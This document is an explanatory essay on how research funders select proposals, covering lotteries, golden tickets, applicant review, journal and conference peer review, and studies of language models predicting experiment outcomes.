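A lottery among the top 20% of proposals loses little of the benefit of scoring, but a lottery that excludes only the weakest proposals loses most of it. Stafford, in *Distributed Peer Review*, suggests that reviewers might agree more easily on which projects cannot work, perhaps the bottom 10%, than on which are best. That may be true, but even if reviewers removed exactly the 10% of projects that would have produced nothing, the average result would rise by only a ninth.

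Another objection is that partial lotteries can be unfair. If every reviewer gives one proposal a 9 out of 10 and another a 6, a draw that gives every proposal above 5 an equal chance can fund the second and reject the first. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) criticizes the usual form of partial lottery for this, arguing that a funder should not reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds.

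The Swiss National Science Foundation has a method that limits the lottery to proposals that could fall on either side of the funding line. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, use a statistical model to estimate each proposal's expected rank and a range of plausible ranks. Suppose there are 20 proposals and money for eight. A proposal with an expected rank of 3 and a range of 1 to 6 is funded, and one with an expected rank of 16 and a range of 12 to 19 is rejected. A proposal with an expected rank of 9 and a range of 5 to 13 could belong in the top eight or below it, so it enters the lottery.

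Panels may be reluctant to admit that they cannot tell proposals apart. When Swiss fellowship panels could draw lots, they did so for only 8 of 134 applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (2021). Separate panels often disagree, so the order was probably uncertain for many more. A statistical rule for choosing which proposals enter the draw doesn't depend on the panel's confidence, but the funder still has to decide how wide a range of ranks to use, and a wider range includes more proposals.

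### What funders have learned from lotteries

In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major funder to adopt a partial lottery, which it used for its Explorer Grants for unconventional ideas, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. In a later survey, published as *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), applicants favored random selection by roughly two to one. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, used a lottery in its Experiment! scheme. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* describes how the scheme's jury sorted anonymous proposals into "top", "entry in lottery" and "not fundable", which let it keep outstanding proposals out of the draw.

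Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants of about £10,000 by lottery. Around 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 per round. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the scheme with the academy's fellowships, which did not use a lottery, and attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery.

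The lottery also changed who won. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that before the lottery, non-white researchers made up 25% of applicants but only 19% of winners. Afterwards, they made up 35% of applicants and 34% of winners. A random draw should close a gap that came from assessors' rankings. The figures don't show whether the old gap reflected bias or differences between the proposals.

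None of this shows whether the lottery winners did better or worse research than the applicants a ranking would have selected. The academy extended the trial to 2028 partly because the grants last up to two years, so the trial's first three years were too short to measure results.

Lotteries could eventually provide better evidence on peer review. Lindner and Nakamura objected that staff hand-pick many of the funded grants with poor scores. A lottery picks winners at random from a pool of proposals, so staff choices cannot distort the relation between scores and results within that pool. Comparing winners with losers would also measure the effect of funding. However, the funder would have to record a score for each proposal, not just whether it passed, and would need nearly 800 winners to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

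### Golden tickets and the lone enthusiast

A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Supporters argue that averaging scores favors proposals nobody dislikes over those that one well-informed reviewer loves. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer a golden ticket in its Villum Experiment program since 2017. NSF's technology directorate described a similar idea in 2023, and the agency proposed trials in its budget request for fiscal year 2027.

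Panels would have many chances to use a golden ticket. Wang reports that in one Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary. But the published study of Villum's program covers how grantees perceive risk, not what their projects produced, and NSF's proposal came with no evaluation of outcomes.

Wang therefore tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on a different kind of decision. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for accepted and rejected papers. Wang took 10,625 rejected submissions from 2017 to 2024, leaving out 2020 because its scoring scale had only four values. Usually three to five reviewers had scored each paper. He then asked which of these papers the conference should have accepted if it had had extra places, and compared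 five rules for filling them:

- **Panel mean** takes the rejected papers with the best average scores.
- **Highest score** takes those with the best single score.
- **Score variance** takes those whose reviewers disagreed most, in either direction.
- **Minority support** takes those with an unusually large gap between the best and second-best scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers.
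- **A lottery** draws from all the rejected papers.

Wang ranked each paper's citations over about two years against those of other submissions from the same year. The table shows how many percentile points each rule gained over the lottery. The number of extra places is expressed as a percentage of the papers accepted that year.

| Rule | 1% extra places | 2% | 5% | 10% | 95% interval at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
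| Panel mean | 10.69 | 8.27 | 6.99 | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | 9.23 | 8.20 | 6.11 | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Score variance | 0.71 | 1.74 | 0.58 | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Minority support | 3.77 | 1.48 | −2.51 | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Choosing the next papers in the ordinary ranking clearly beat a lottery, so the scores helped predict citations even among rejected papers. The gain of 6.63 points is about 0.25 standard deviations. With 686 places for 10,625 papers, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.13 between average scores and citations within the rejected group.

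Minority support did no better than the lottery. With 10% extra places, papers chosen by minority support ranked 7.75 points lower on average than those chosen by panel mean (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Wang also paired papers with the same average score and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference was 0.17 points (interval −2.60 to 2.76), so one reviewer's enthusiasm added no detectable information beyond the average score.

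Real golden tickets would not necessarily work like a lottery. A reviewer with one ticket would probably use it on the proposal they liked most, and choosing by highest score did nearly as well as choosing by average. But papers with a very high top score tend to have good averages too, and their advantage disappeared when Wang adjusted for the average. A ticket might therefore pick good work mostly when the other reviewers also thought fairly well of it, and then the funder could find the same work by moving its funding line.

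Reviewers may also know things that their scores don't express. A reviewer who can rescue only one proposal might think harder about the choice than one filling in a form. Wang could not reproduce that limit, and he could not identify lenient reviewers because the conference gives reviewers a new alias for each paper. Some apparent enthusiasts may have given every paper high scores, which would make minority support look less useful than it is.

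Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. The share was 3% or less for papers from 2019 and 2021, but around 40% from 2022 onward. Under each of three assumptions he tried about the missing papers, including that all of them ranked last, panel mean still gained 5 to 10 points and minority support gained nothing. But if most of the papers that a lone supporter was right about are among those missing, his comparison would not detect it.

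Golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs, which barely affect average percentiles. If a rule picked 100 papers and one of them rose from the middle of the ranking to the top, the average would rise by only half a percentile point. The reviewers were also judging finished papers, so the information that Wang found just below the acceptance line may be weaker or absent in grant scores.

### Whether disagreement predicts citations

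Wang's results also help explain two earlier studies that seem to conflict. Barnett and colleagues (2018) found no relation between reviewers' disagreement and citations, whether they measured disagreement by the standard deviation or the range of scores. But they studied only funded applications, and a proposal with one enthusiast and several doubters would usually have been rejected. Xie and colleagues (2024) studied papers from the same conference as Wang and found that papers with more reviewer disagreement tended to receive more citations, even among rejected papers.

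Wang estimates that choosing the papers whose reviewers disagreed most gives a small gain over a lottery, but the estimate depends on which years he includes. Through 2023, the gain was 3.82 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Adding 2024 reduced it to 1.91 points and made it uncertain. Disagreement may therefore predict citations slightly, but choosing by average score did better by 4.72 points.

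NSF could test this further by funding some proposals with golden tickets and an equal number of the next-best proposals by average score. If the true difference were as large as the one Wang found, about 0.29 standard deviations, the agency would need around 180 projects of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it. It would need far more to compare how often each kind produced breakthroughs.

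### Applicants as reviewers

Under distributed peer review, everyone who applies for funding must review several competing proposals. Astronomers developed the idea to allocate time on shared telescopes. *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009) proposed that each project's leader assess a few proposals from the same subfield. The ALMA observatory in Chile tried distributed review on 249 proposals and then became the first observatory to allocate most of its observing time this way, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022).

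*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with an ordinary panel using the same 140 proposals to the Volkswagen Foundation. The 323 applicants and co-applicants scored four or five proposals each, so every proposal got about ten reviews. The foundation dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the rest. In the separate panel process, staff removed about half the proposals. Two of the eight panel members reviewed each remaining proposal, and the panel met to discuss 42 of them.

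The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. Two random draws of the same sizes would have shared about one proposal. The foundation agreed to fund all 18 projects, but that is too few to show which method led to better choices, and it is too early for the projects to have produced results.

The applicants' choices were also unstable. When Butters and colleagues repeatedly resampled the reviewers' scores, an average of 5.5 of the ten winners won again. New reviewers would probably have chosen fewer of them, because the resampling reused the scores that had made those proposals win. Differences between proposals explained only 8.9% of the variation in scores, which gives an average of ten reviews a reliability of about 0.49. If scores are normally distributed, a new set of applicants would have picked about three of the same ten winners.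 The panel therefore agreed with the applicants about as much as another group of applicants would have.

Stafford, who worked on the study, argues that no number of additional reviews would produce a stable ranking. That seems too strong, since by the same calculation about 31 reviews per proposal would bring the reliability to 0.75.

Applicants also have a reason to mark down their rivals. In the Volkswagen trial, a few reviewers consistently gave scores well below the average, although dropping the extreme scores removed most of these low scores. One applicant could affect the scores of only four or five of the other 139 proposals, so cheating would rarely have changed who won. A funder can remove the incentive by splitting applications into two pools and having each applicant review only proposals from the other pool, but this makes it harder to find suitable reviewers when topics vary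 widely.

The main proven benefit of distributed review is speed. Reviewing took about six weeks, compared with 13 to 14 for the panel process. Butters and colleagues report that a trial at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, cut the time to a decision by 53% to 65%. From October 2026, UKRI is using distributed review more widely for competitions that attract many applications.

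Distributed peer review does not save work overall. The Research on Research Institute's summary *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* reports that the average person spent about 60% less time reviewing, but with 323 reviewers instead of eight, the total rose from 279 hours to 1,763.

### Whether the ranking is worth its cost

Even 1,763 hours is small next to the time scientists spend writing proposals. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites an Australian study in which applicants bore 85% of a competition's costs, review accounted for 10% and administration for 5%. Other studies found that writing a proposal takes about 25 to 50 days. With success rates between 10% and 25%, that amounts to 100 to 500 days of work for each funded project. Most of these figures come from scientists' own estimates,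 which may be inaccurate, and some of the time is useful because writing a proposal can improve an idea.

The time spent on applications matters more when grants are small. Suppose applicants spend a total of 300 days for each grant awarded, and a working year has 220 days. That is about 11% of the labor funded by a grant that pays three scientists for four years, but more than all the labor funded by a grant that pays one scientist for a year. Schweiger and colleagues describe a private computer science competition in which 1,090 applicants sought two awards worth $120,000 in total. If each application cost $110 to prepare, the applicants together spent about as much as the competition gave out.

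Replacing a ranking with a lottery saves little time unless applicants also spend less time writing. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) predicts that they would, because more proposals qualify and qualifying earns only a chance of funding. More applications could cancel out that saving, as the British Academy's experience shows. If 70% more people apply, each must spend 41% less time on an application to keep the total time the same. The academy now requires rejected applicants to wait a full round before resubmitting the same proposal (*BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*).

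A lottery that saves applicants time also selects weaker projects on average. Under the assumptions in the first table, a funder that draws lots among the top 20% of proposals instead of funding the top 10% loses 0.07 standard deviations of value per project. If one standard deviation is $2 million, that is $140,000 per grant. If a day of a scientist's time is worth $500, the lottery would have to save 280 days per award to make up for the loss. With ten applicants per award, that is 28 days each, about as long as many spend on the whole proposal.

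For small grants, a lottery can save more than it loses. If the standard deviation is $200,000, the lottery loses $14,000 per grant and breaks even if each applicant saves just under three days. A partial lottery therefore makes more sense for a £10,000 grant than for a large NIH project, unless scores predict results much less well than assumed here. Shorter proposals could save applicants time on grants of any size while keeping the ranking, if reviewers can judge them about as well as long ones.

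## Judging a plan, judging a result, and what the proposer knows

Lotteries, golden tickets and distributed review change how a funder uses reviewers' opinions, but they don't make it easier to tell which plan will succeed. In some kinds of work, checking a result is far easier than producing it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two by making sure that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, even if they couldn't solve the puzzle themselves. AI researchers call this difference in difficulty the generator–verifier gap.

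The weak correlations between review scores and results suggest that this gap is much smaller for research plans. If it were as large, a scientist with no good ideas could still reliably pick the best of other people's.

### Proposing, ranking and grading

"Judging research" can refer to three different tasks. A scientist who proposes a direction has to think of a question, a way to answer it, and a reason to expect the answer to matter. A reviewer who ranks proposed directions compares other people's plans. A reader who grades finished work has the data and results as well as the plan.

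Grading a finished result is the closest of these tasks to checking a solved sudoku. A mathematician can follow a proof line by line, and a statistician can rerun an analysis. But even a finished paper doesn't show whether other scientists will use it, so grading its importance is still partly a forecast.

Writing a proposal takes weeks, while a reviewer can read one in a few hours. But the reviewer's judgment of the plan is not necessarily more accurate than the proposer's. Unlike a completed sudoku, a research plan can't be fully checked by reading it, because most of its value depends on results that don't exist yet. If a biologist proposes that blocking a certain protein will slow a tumor, neither she nor the reviewer knows whether it will. The reviewer has to forecast the same experiment, usually knowing less about the protein, but with the advantage of seeing competing plans and being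 less attached to any of them.

Suppose that 20% of the variation in projects' influence comes from qualities visible in the plan, 40% from how the experiments turn out, and 40% from how other scientists respond, and that these three sources are unrelated. A perfect judge of plans could then give ratings that correlate with influence at no more than √0.20, or about 0.45. A perfect judge of finished work, who also knows how the experiments turned out, could reach √0.60, or about 0.77.

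### How well reviewers judge finished work

If missing results are the main obstacle to prediction, journal reviewers, who see the results, should predict influence better than grant reviewers do. Some of the most favorable evidence comes from economics. In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) matched submissions at four leading journals to later citations and found that referees' recommendations strongly predicted them. The data covered about 30,000 submissions, according to *What does peer review know?*, Clancy's review of this research. Because economists often post drafts before publication, the researchers could also follow rejected papers. Those with better recommendations also received more citations, so journal prestige cannot explain the whole relation.

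Medical journals also did well on average but missed the most cited papers. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite journals. Manuscripts with worse reviews received fewer citations once published, and those that editors rejected without review received fewer than those they sent to reviewers. But the journals rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

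Missing all 14 is some evidence that the journals were poor at recognizing exceptional papers, but not strong evidence, because they published only 62 of the manuscripts, about 8% of those that eventually appeared anywhere. A random draw of that size would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. If the journals' decisions had a correlation of 0.2 with citations, and both were normally distributed, the journals would have accepted two or three of the 14 on average and missed all of them about 7% of the time. Editors may also have rejected some excellent laboratory studies because they were of little use to practicing doctors.

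Journals seem better at recognizing weak papers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Since both were in the same journal, a less prestigious journal can't explain the gap. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found a similar gap at a journal for social simulation. The papers it published averaged 34.4 citations, while those it rejected that later appeared in other journals averaged 13.7.

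The same pattern appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014, its organizers had two separate committees review 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, later compared reviewers' scores for papers from the whole conference with the logarithm of seven years of citations.

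| What reviewers scored | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

Cortes and Lawrence, who had organized the conference, concluded that its reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Part of this difference arises because the conference accepted only about a quarter of submissions, so the accepted papers covered a narrower range of scores. If scores and the logarithm of citations follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers implies about 0.30 among all submissions and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so chance might explain the rest of the drop.

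Reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their opinion of a paper's quality did. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other scientists are also more likely to cite. If so, confidence predicted citations because it reflected clear writing rather than a judgment about the science.

Reviewers did not agree much more when they had the results. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, while the average of three preliminary NIH scores has a reliability of 0.61. The Scientist's *Useless Peer Review?* describes a study by Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki in which experts scored more than 6,000 published papers. The experts gave the same paper the same score about half the time, only slightly more often than by chance. The papers had already passed peer review, which probably made them harder to tell apart.

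Some of the disagreement is about matters that nobody can simply check. According to *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, several editors of one journal who screened the same submissions agreed only modestly, mainly because they differed over criteria such as novelty and likely interest. Reviewers may also concentrate on what they can check. Clancy describes a study by Teplitskiy and Bakanic (2016) in which the review scores of 167 articles in a leading sociology journal had no significant relation to the articles' citations. The reviewers wrote mostly about the soundness of the arguments and their general impressions, and none discussed how often a paper might be cited.

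The NeurIPS correlation of about 0.30 across all submissions is higher than the estimate of 0.19 for NIH applications under similar assumptions. But the NeurIPS figure uses the logarithm of citations to single papers, while the NIH figure uses the raw number of citations to everything a grant produced, so the difference may not come from reviewing finished work instead of proposals. A better test would have the same reviewers score a set of projects twice, before the work began and after it ended. Until someone does that, the evidence suggests at most a modest advantage for judging finished work. Clancy looks at grants and journals together and concludes that reviewers' opinions contain real but weak information, which at best roughly doubles the chance of picking a hit.

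### What authors know about their own papers

The person who did the work might be a better judge than the reviewers. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, tested this at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Just after the 2023 submission deadline, they asked authors with more than one submission to rank their own papers by quality. An author who ranks papers cannot call them all excellent. The researchers received rankings from 1,342 authors and later found citation records for 1,527 papers by 797 of them.

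Su and colleagues compared the paper each author ranked first with the one that author ranked last. They then made the same comparison using the reviewers' scores for each author's papers. The table shows average citations over 16 months.

| Method of choosing | Accepted, best | Accepted, worst | Rejected, best | Rejected, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
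| Reviewers' final scores | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Authors' favorite papers received about twice as many citations as their least favorite, whether or not the conference accepted them. The citation differences between papers that reviewers scored high and low were smaller and not statistically significant. Su and colleagues concluded that authors predict citations better than reviewers do.

Among the accepted papers, however, that conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors had ranked first and reviewers had scored below the authors' other submissions. If it counts once among the 280 papers in each group, removing it reduces the gap for authors' rankings from 13.5 citations to about 10 and increases the gap for reviewers' scores from 8 to about 11. Authors' rankings would then have no advantage over reviewers' scores. The median was also only slightly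 higher for authors' favorite papers, at 8 citations against 6 for their least favorite.

The rejected papers are better evidence for the authors, because the most cited of them had 253 citations, too few to create the gap on its own. But the comparison still favors the authors somewhat. Separating accepted from rejected papers narrows the range of reviewers' scores more than the range of authors' rankings, because the conference used the scores to make its decisions. The safest conclusion is that authors know something the scores leave out, because even among papers with similar scores, those their authors preferred received more citations.

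Authors may have relied partly on other people's reactions rather than their own insight into the science. More than a quarter of the submissions were public before the deadline, so their authors could have seen how colleagues responded. Authors also knew if another conference had rejected a paper. And they may have promoted their favorites more. Su and colleagues argue that promotion at the conference cannot explain the gap, because favorites were already ahead in the two months after it opened, too soon for most new papers to cite what people had heard there. But many authors had posted their papers months earlier and could have promoted them then. The gap remained when the researchers excluded self-citations.

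A funder who used proposers' opinions would face two further problems. These authors had already seen their results, so their rankings don't show how well they could have predicted them. Each author also compared only their own papers. A biologist may know which of her three ideas is best without knowing whether it is better than a rival's, which is what a funder has to decide.

Proposers may also answer differently when money or prestige is at stake. The rankings did not affect decisions in 2023, but ICML planned to use them from 2026. An author with one excellent paper and one borderline paper might rank the borderline one first, expecting reviewers to accept the excellent one anyway. Su and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a suitable scoring rule makes honest ranking the best strategy under certain conditions. A funder could ask applicants with several proposals to rank them,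 but would need to check that applicants still ranked honestly.

### Why plans and results favor different projects

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, use a mathematical model to show why a scientist who knows something her colleagues don't may have trouble getting money for a project but little trouble publishing its results. They call judging a plan before the work is done ex ante review, and judging finished work ex post review.

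In their model, research is valuable if it changes what scientists believe:

value of an experiment = sum over possible results of (probability of the result × value of the change in belief)

A scientist who wants to publish uses her own beliefs to estimate how likely each result is, and her colleagues' current beliefs to estimate how much it would change what they think. Reviewers of her proposal base both estimates on their own beliefs and their colleagues', so her private reasons for optimism don't count.

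For example, a scientist proposes an experiment that would settle whether a claim is true. She believes the claim is 90% likely to be true, while her colleagues, including the reviewers, put it at 20%. The value of a change in belief is the squared distance between the old belief and the truth, a standard measure in forecasting. If the claim is true, her colleagues' belief moves from 0.2 to 1, a value of 0.8², or 0.64. If it is false, their belief moves from 0.2 to 0, a value of 0.2², or 0.04. She therefore expects a value of 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 0.58, while the reviewers expect 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16.

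She could instead study a claim that everyone, including her, considers 50% likely. Everyone would then agree that either result is worth 0.25. She should choose the disputed claim if she wants to publish something influential, and the 50% claim if she wants to win a grant.

Review of results therefore rewards a scientist for surprising her colleagues, while review of plans rewards projects they already expect to be informative. Reviewers in this model pass over the bold experiment because they think it will probably confirm what they already believe, not because they are afraid of risk. They may be right. In the example, the disputed claim is the better choice only if its true probability is above 35%, so a funder would have to know whose beliefs are more accurate.

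The outcome also depends on whose learning the reviewers consider. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a field in which 70% of scientists are certain that there is no life on Mars and 30% are certain that there is. A reviewer who cares only about her own learning sees no value in a decisive test, because she thinks she already knows the answer. If reviewers value the test by the share of colleagues whose minds it would change, the majority value it at 0.3 and the minority at 0.7, for an average of 0.42 across all reviewers. A funder that wants to settle controversies should therefore ask reviewers what the field would learn. NIH's definition of overall impact is closer to this approach, because it refers to influence on a field.

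Gross and Bergstrom also see this as a reason to hold panel meetings, since discussion can show reviewers where their colleagues disagree. The experiments on panel discussion did not test for this benefit.

The model assumes, for simplicity, that scientists know roughly what their colleagues believe, agree on how to interpret any result, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. It also assumes that they choose projects one at a time without competing for grants, and that all questions are equally important. A real reviewer might well support a treatment with a small chance of working because the disease is deadly. The model describes which projects each kind of review encourages, so it provides no evidence about how accurately reviewers judge them.

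Judging results also has a drawback: it can reward scientists for reporting only their most striking findings. Some journals therefore review a study's design before reviewers can be swayed by the results, and promise to publish the study whatever they are. This format is called a Registered Report. The model predicts that it will encourage scientists to ask more cautious questions. But Gross and Bergstrom cite a comparison by Soderberg and colleagues (2021) in which Registered Reports did well against ordinary papers on a range of quality measures.

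### What reviewers can check in a plan

Some parts of judging a plan resemble checking a sudoku, because the reviewer needs only the plan and existing knowledge. One fatal flaw can be enough to reject a proposal, just as one repeated digit in a row proves that a grid is wrong. Suppose a trial will give 50 patients a new drug and 50 a placebo, to detect a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 55%. Without knowing whether the drug works, a reviewer can do a short calculation to show that the trial would miss an effect of this size more than nine times in ten, and that it needs about 1,560 patients in each group.

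Reviewers can also recognize some infeasible plans. A team can't recruit 1,000 patients in a country where only 200 people have the disease, or buy a $3 million instrument with a $1 million grant. Similarly, one earlier paper can show that the proposed work has already been done, but a reviewer has to know the field or search it well to find that paper. Repeating the work can still be worth funding if the aim is to replicate a doubtful finding.

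Feasibility becomes much harder to judge when a plan depends on a method that nobody has tried. The NIH reviewers who told Mario Capecchi to drop his gene-altering project thought it had almost no chance of working. They were forecasting the result of an experiment, not checking a calculation or a budget, and their forecast was wrong. A reviewer who calls a plan infeasible should therefore be able to point to the number, known fact or earlier result that rules it out.

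No comparable check can show that a sound plan is worth funding. Two trials may have adequate samples, realistic budgets and original questions, yet one may change medical practice while the other finds nothing useful. To rank them, a reviewer has to predict what each trial will find and what other people will do with the results, neither of which is in the plans.

The value of the easier checks depends on what share of the plans a funder receives are bad. Removing proposals with fatal flaws, which would produce nothing, raises the average result only slightly if they make up 10% of the total, but makes it two and a half times as large if they make up 60%.

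## Tests of people and language models at predicting which ideas work

Researchers can test forecasting more directly than grant data usually allow by asking people or AI systems to predict how an experiment will turn out, then comparing the predictions with the result. In the best of these tests, researchers run every experiment, including the unpromising ones, so no results are missing for rejected plans. Most of the tests use AI experiments, which may take only hours. Many of the forecasters are language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text.

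### Predicting the next experiment

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test and one of the largest. It used 2,653 of the team's own experiments, which took about 172,000 hours of computing on specialized AI chips. Each experiment changed a standard recipe for training or running an AI model, for example by using a different mix of training data, and measured how much performance rose or fell. A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, read a description of the recipe and the change and predicted the result.

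Across five settings, the model's predicted ranking of the changes had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual ranking when it relied on its general knowledge, and 0.77 when it could also read the records of earlier experiments in the same setting. If predictions and results are normally distributed, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.51 would pick the better of two randomly chosen changes about 68% of the time, and one with 0.77 about 79%. A proposal score with a correlation of 0.2 with results would pick the better of two proposals about 56% of the time.

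The team ran the experiments itself, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the results, but its training data surely included similar changes. Some of the model's skill may come from recognizing variations on changes already tried. A simple statistical method that predicts each result from the most similar earlier experiments reached an average correlation of 0.56.

That method did worse when the earlier records came from other settings. In one case, it predicted that a variant of the training method Muon would help, because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere. But the recipe already used Muon, and the change made performance worse. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly, even without any records.

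Records of past results improved predictions more than a better model or more reasoning did. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models in one setting, and the worst model with records ranked changes better than the best model without records. Longer reasoning raised Claude Opus 5's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 even at the lowest level of reasoning. Grant reviewers seldom have comparable records, such as hundreds of past proposals in the same field with results measured in the same way.

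Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested whether better forecasts lead to better choices, using an AI agent that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments. At each step the agent proposed 15 candidate solutions but ran only one. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, choosing the candidate at random gave an average score of 0.684. When a language model chose by reading the plans, the code and earlier results, the average rose to 0.711. When it could also run small pilot experiments, the average reached 0.729.

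Running all 15 candidates in full and keeping the one that did best in validation would have given 0.748. Reading the candidates gave about 42% of the possible improvement, and adding pilots gave about 70%, even though the pilots used some of the agent's time. A funder that can pay for a cheap pilot may learn more from it than from another reader of the same plan.

### Choosing between published ideas

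These experiments did not include human forecasters. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with experts by asking both which of two ideas from AI papers worked better, a task where guessing would be right half the time. For example, they might see two methods for bypassing a model's safety training and have to say which did better on most of the tests in the paper.

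The team recruited 25 researchers who knew the topics to judge 45 pairs about language-model research. Five of them judged each pair, and their majority choice was right 48.9% of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could search older papers, was right 64.4% of the time.

The experts' result is imprecise because there were only 45 pairs. They got 22 right (49%), with a 95% interval of about 35% to 63%. They may have had no skill, or they may have been more accurate than the 56% expected from a score that correlates at 0.2 with results. The model got 29 right (64%). If the model and the experts were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, a gap this large would still occur by chance more than 10% of the time.

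The experts also disagreed more than the paper suggests. On average, 75.1% of their answers matched the majority, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. But each answer counts toward its own majority, so five people answering by coin toss would average about 69%.

The model's skill is clearer in the full set of 1,585 test pairs, where it was right 77% of the time. The team described the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, so experts might also have done better on the full set. Models without special training scored about 50%, which the paper describes as no better than guessing. But a model earned credit for a pair only if it answered correctly twice, once with the ideas in each order. Random guessing would earn credit only 25% of the time, so these models may have had some skill that they applied inconsistently.

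To rule out memorized answers, Wen and colleagues used test pairs in which at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, limited the search tool to older papers, and removed results from the descriptions of the ideas. They also checked for shortcuts, such as favoring newer or longer ideas, and added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. These features had little effect on the model, though it did somewhat better when the more complicated idea was the winner.

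In the strictest check, the trained model compared unpublished new ideas with the standard methods they were meant to improve on, and was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always picking the standard method might also do well if most of the new ideas failed.

A smaller model can learn the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods. Their small trained model chose the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. No idea appeared in both the training and test sets, but the main test included some ideas that predated the models. They report that the skill carried over to recent papers in other areas.

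These pairs were easier than many real choices because the ideas in each pair differed clearly in performance. Mule and colleagues required a gap of at least about 0.8 standard deviations. If performance follows a normal curve, about 43% of randomly chosen pairs would be closer than that. Wen and colleagues removed ties, and Foster and colleagues dropped near-ties from the pairs they used to develop their method.

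Funders mostly have trouble with close calls. If proposal quality were normally distributed and scores measured it perfectly, proposals at the 8th and 14th percentiles would differ by only about a third of a standard deviation. A model that is right 77% of the time on clear cases would probably be right much less often on pairs this close. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models compare machine-learning solutions. Across 18,438 pairs, the models were right only 61.5% of the time, even when given a report analyzing the data.

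### Forecasts outside AI research

Models did not have the same advantage in *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a set of 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from studies published after March 31, 2025, so that the answers would not be in the models' training data. The models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. These scores can't be compared with a single chance level, because some questions were multiple choice and others required a number or an explanation.

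The experts were much better than the models at knowing which outcomes they could predict. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how predictable they considered the outcome. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may do better. The experts' performance suggests that a funder could learn more by asking human reviewers which of a plan's results they feel able to predict, instead of asking only for a score.

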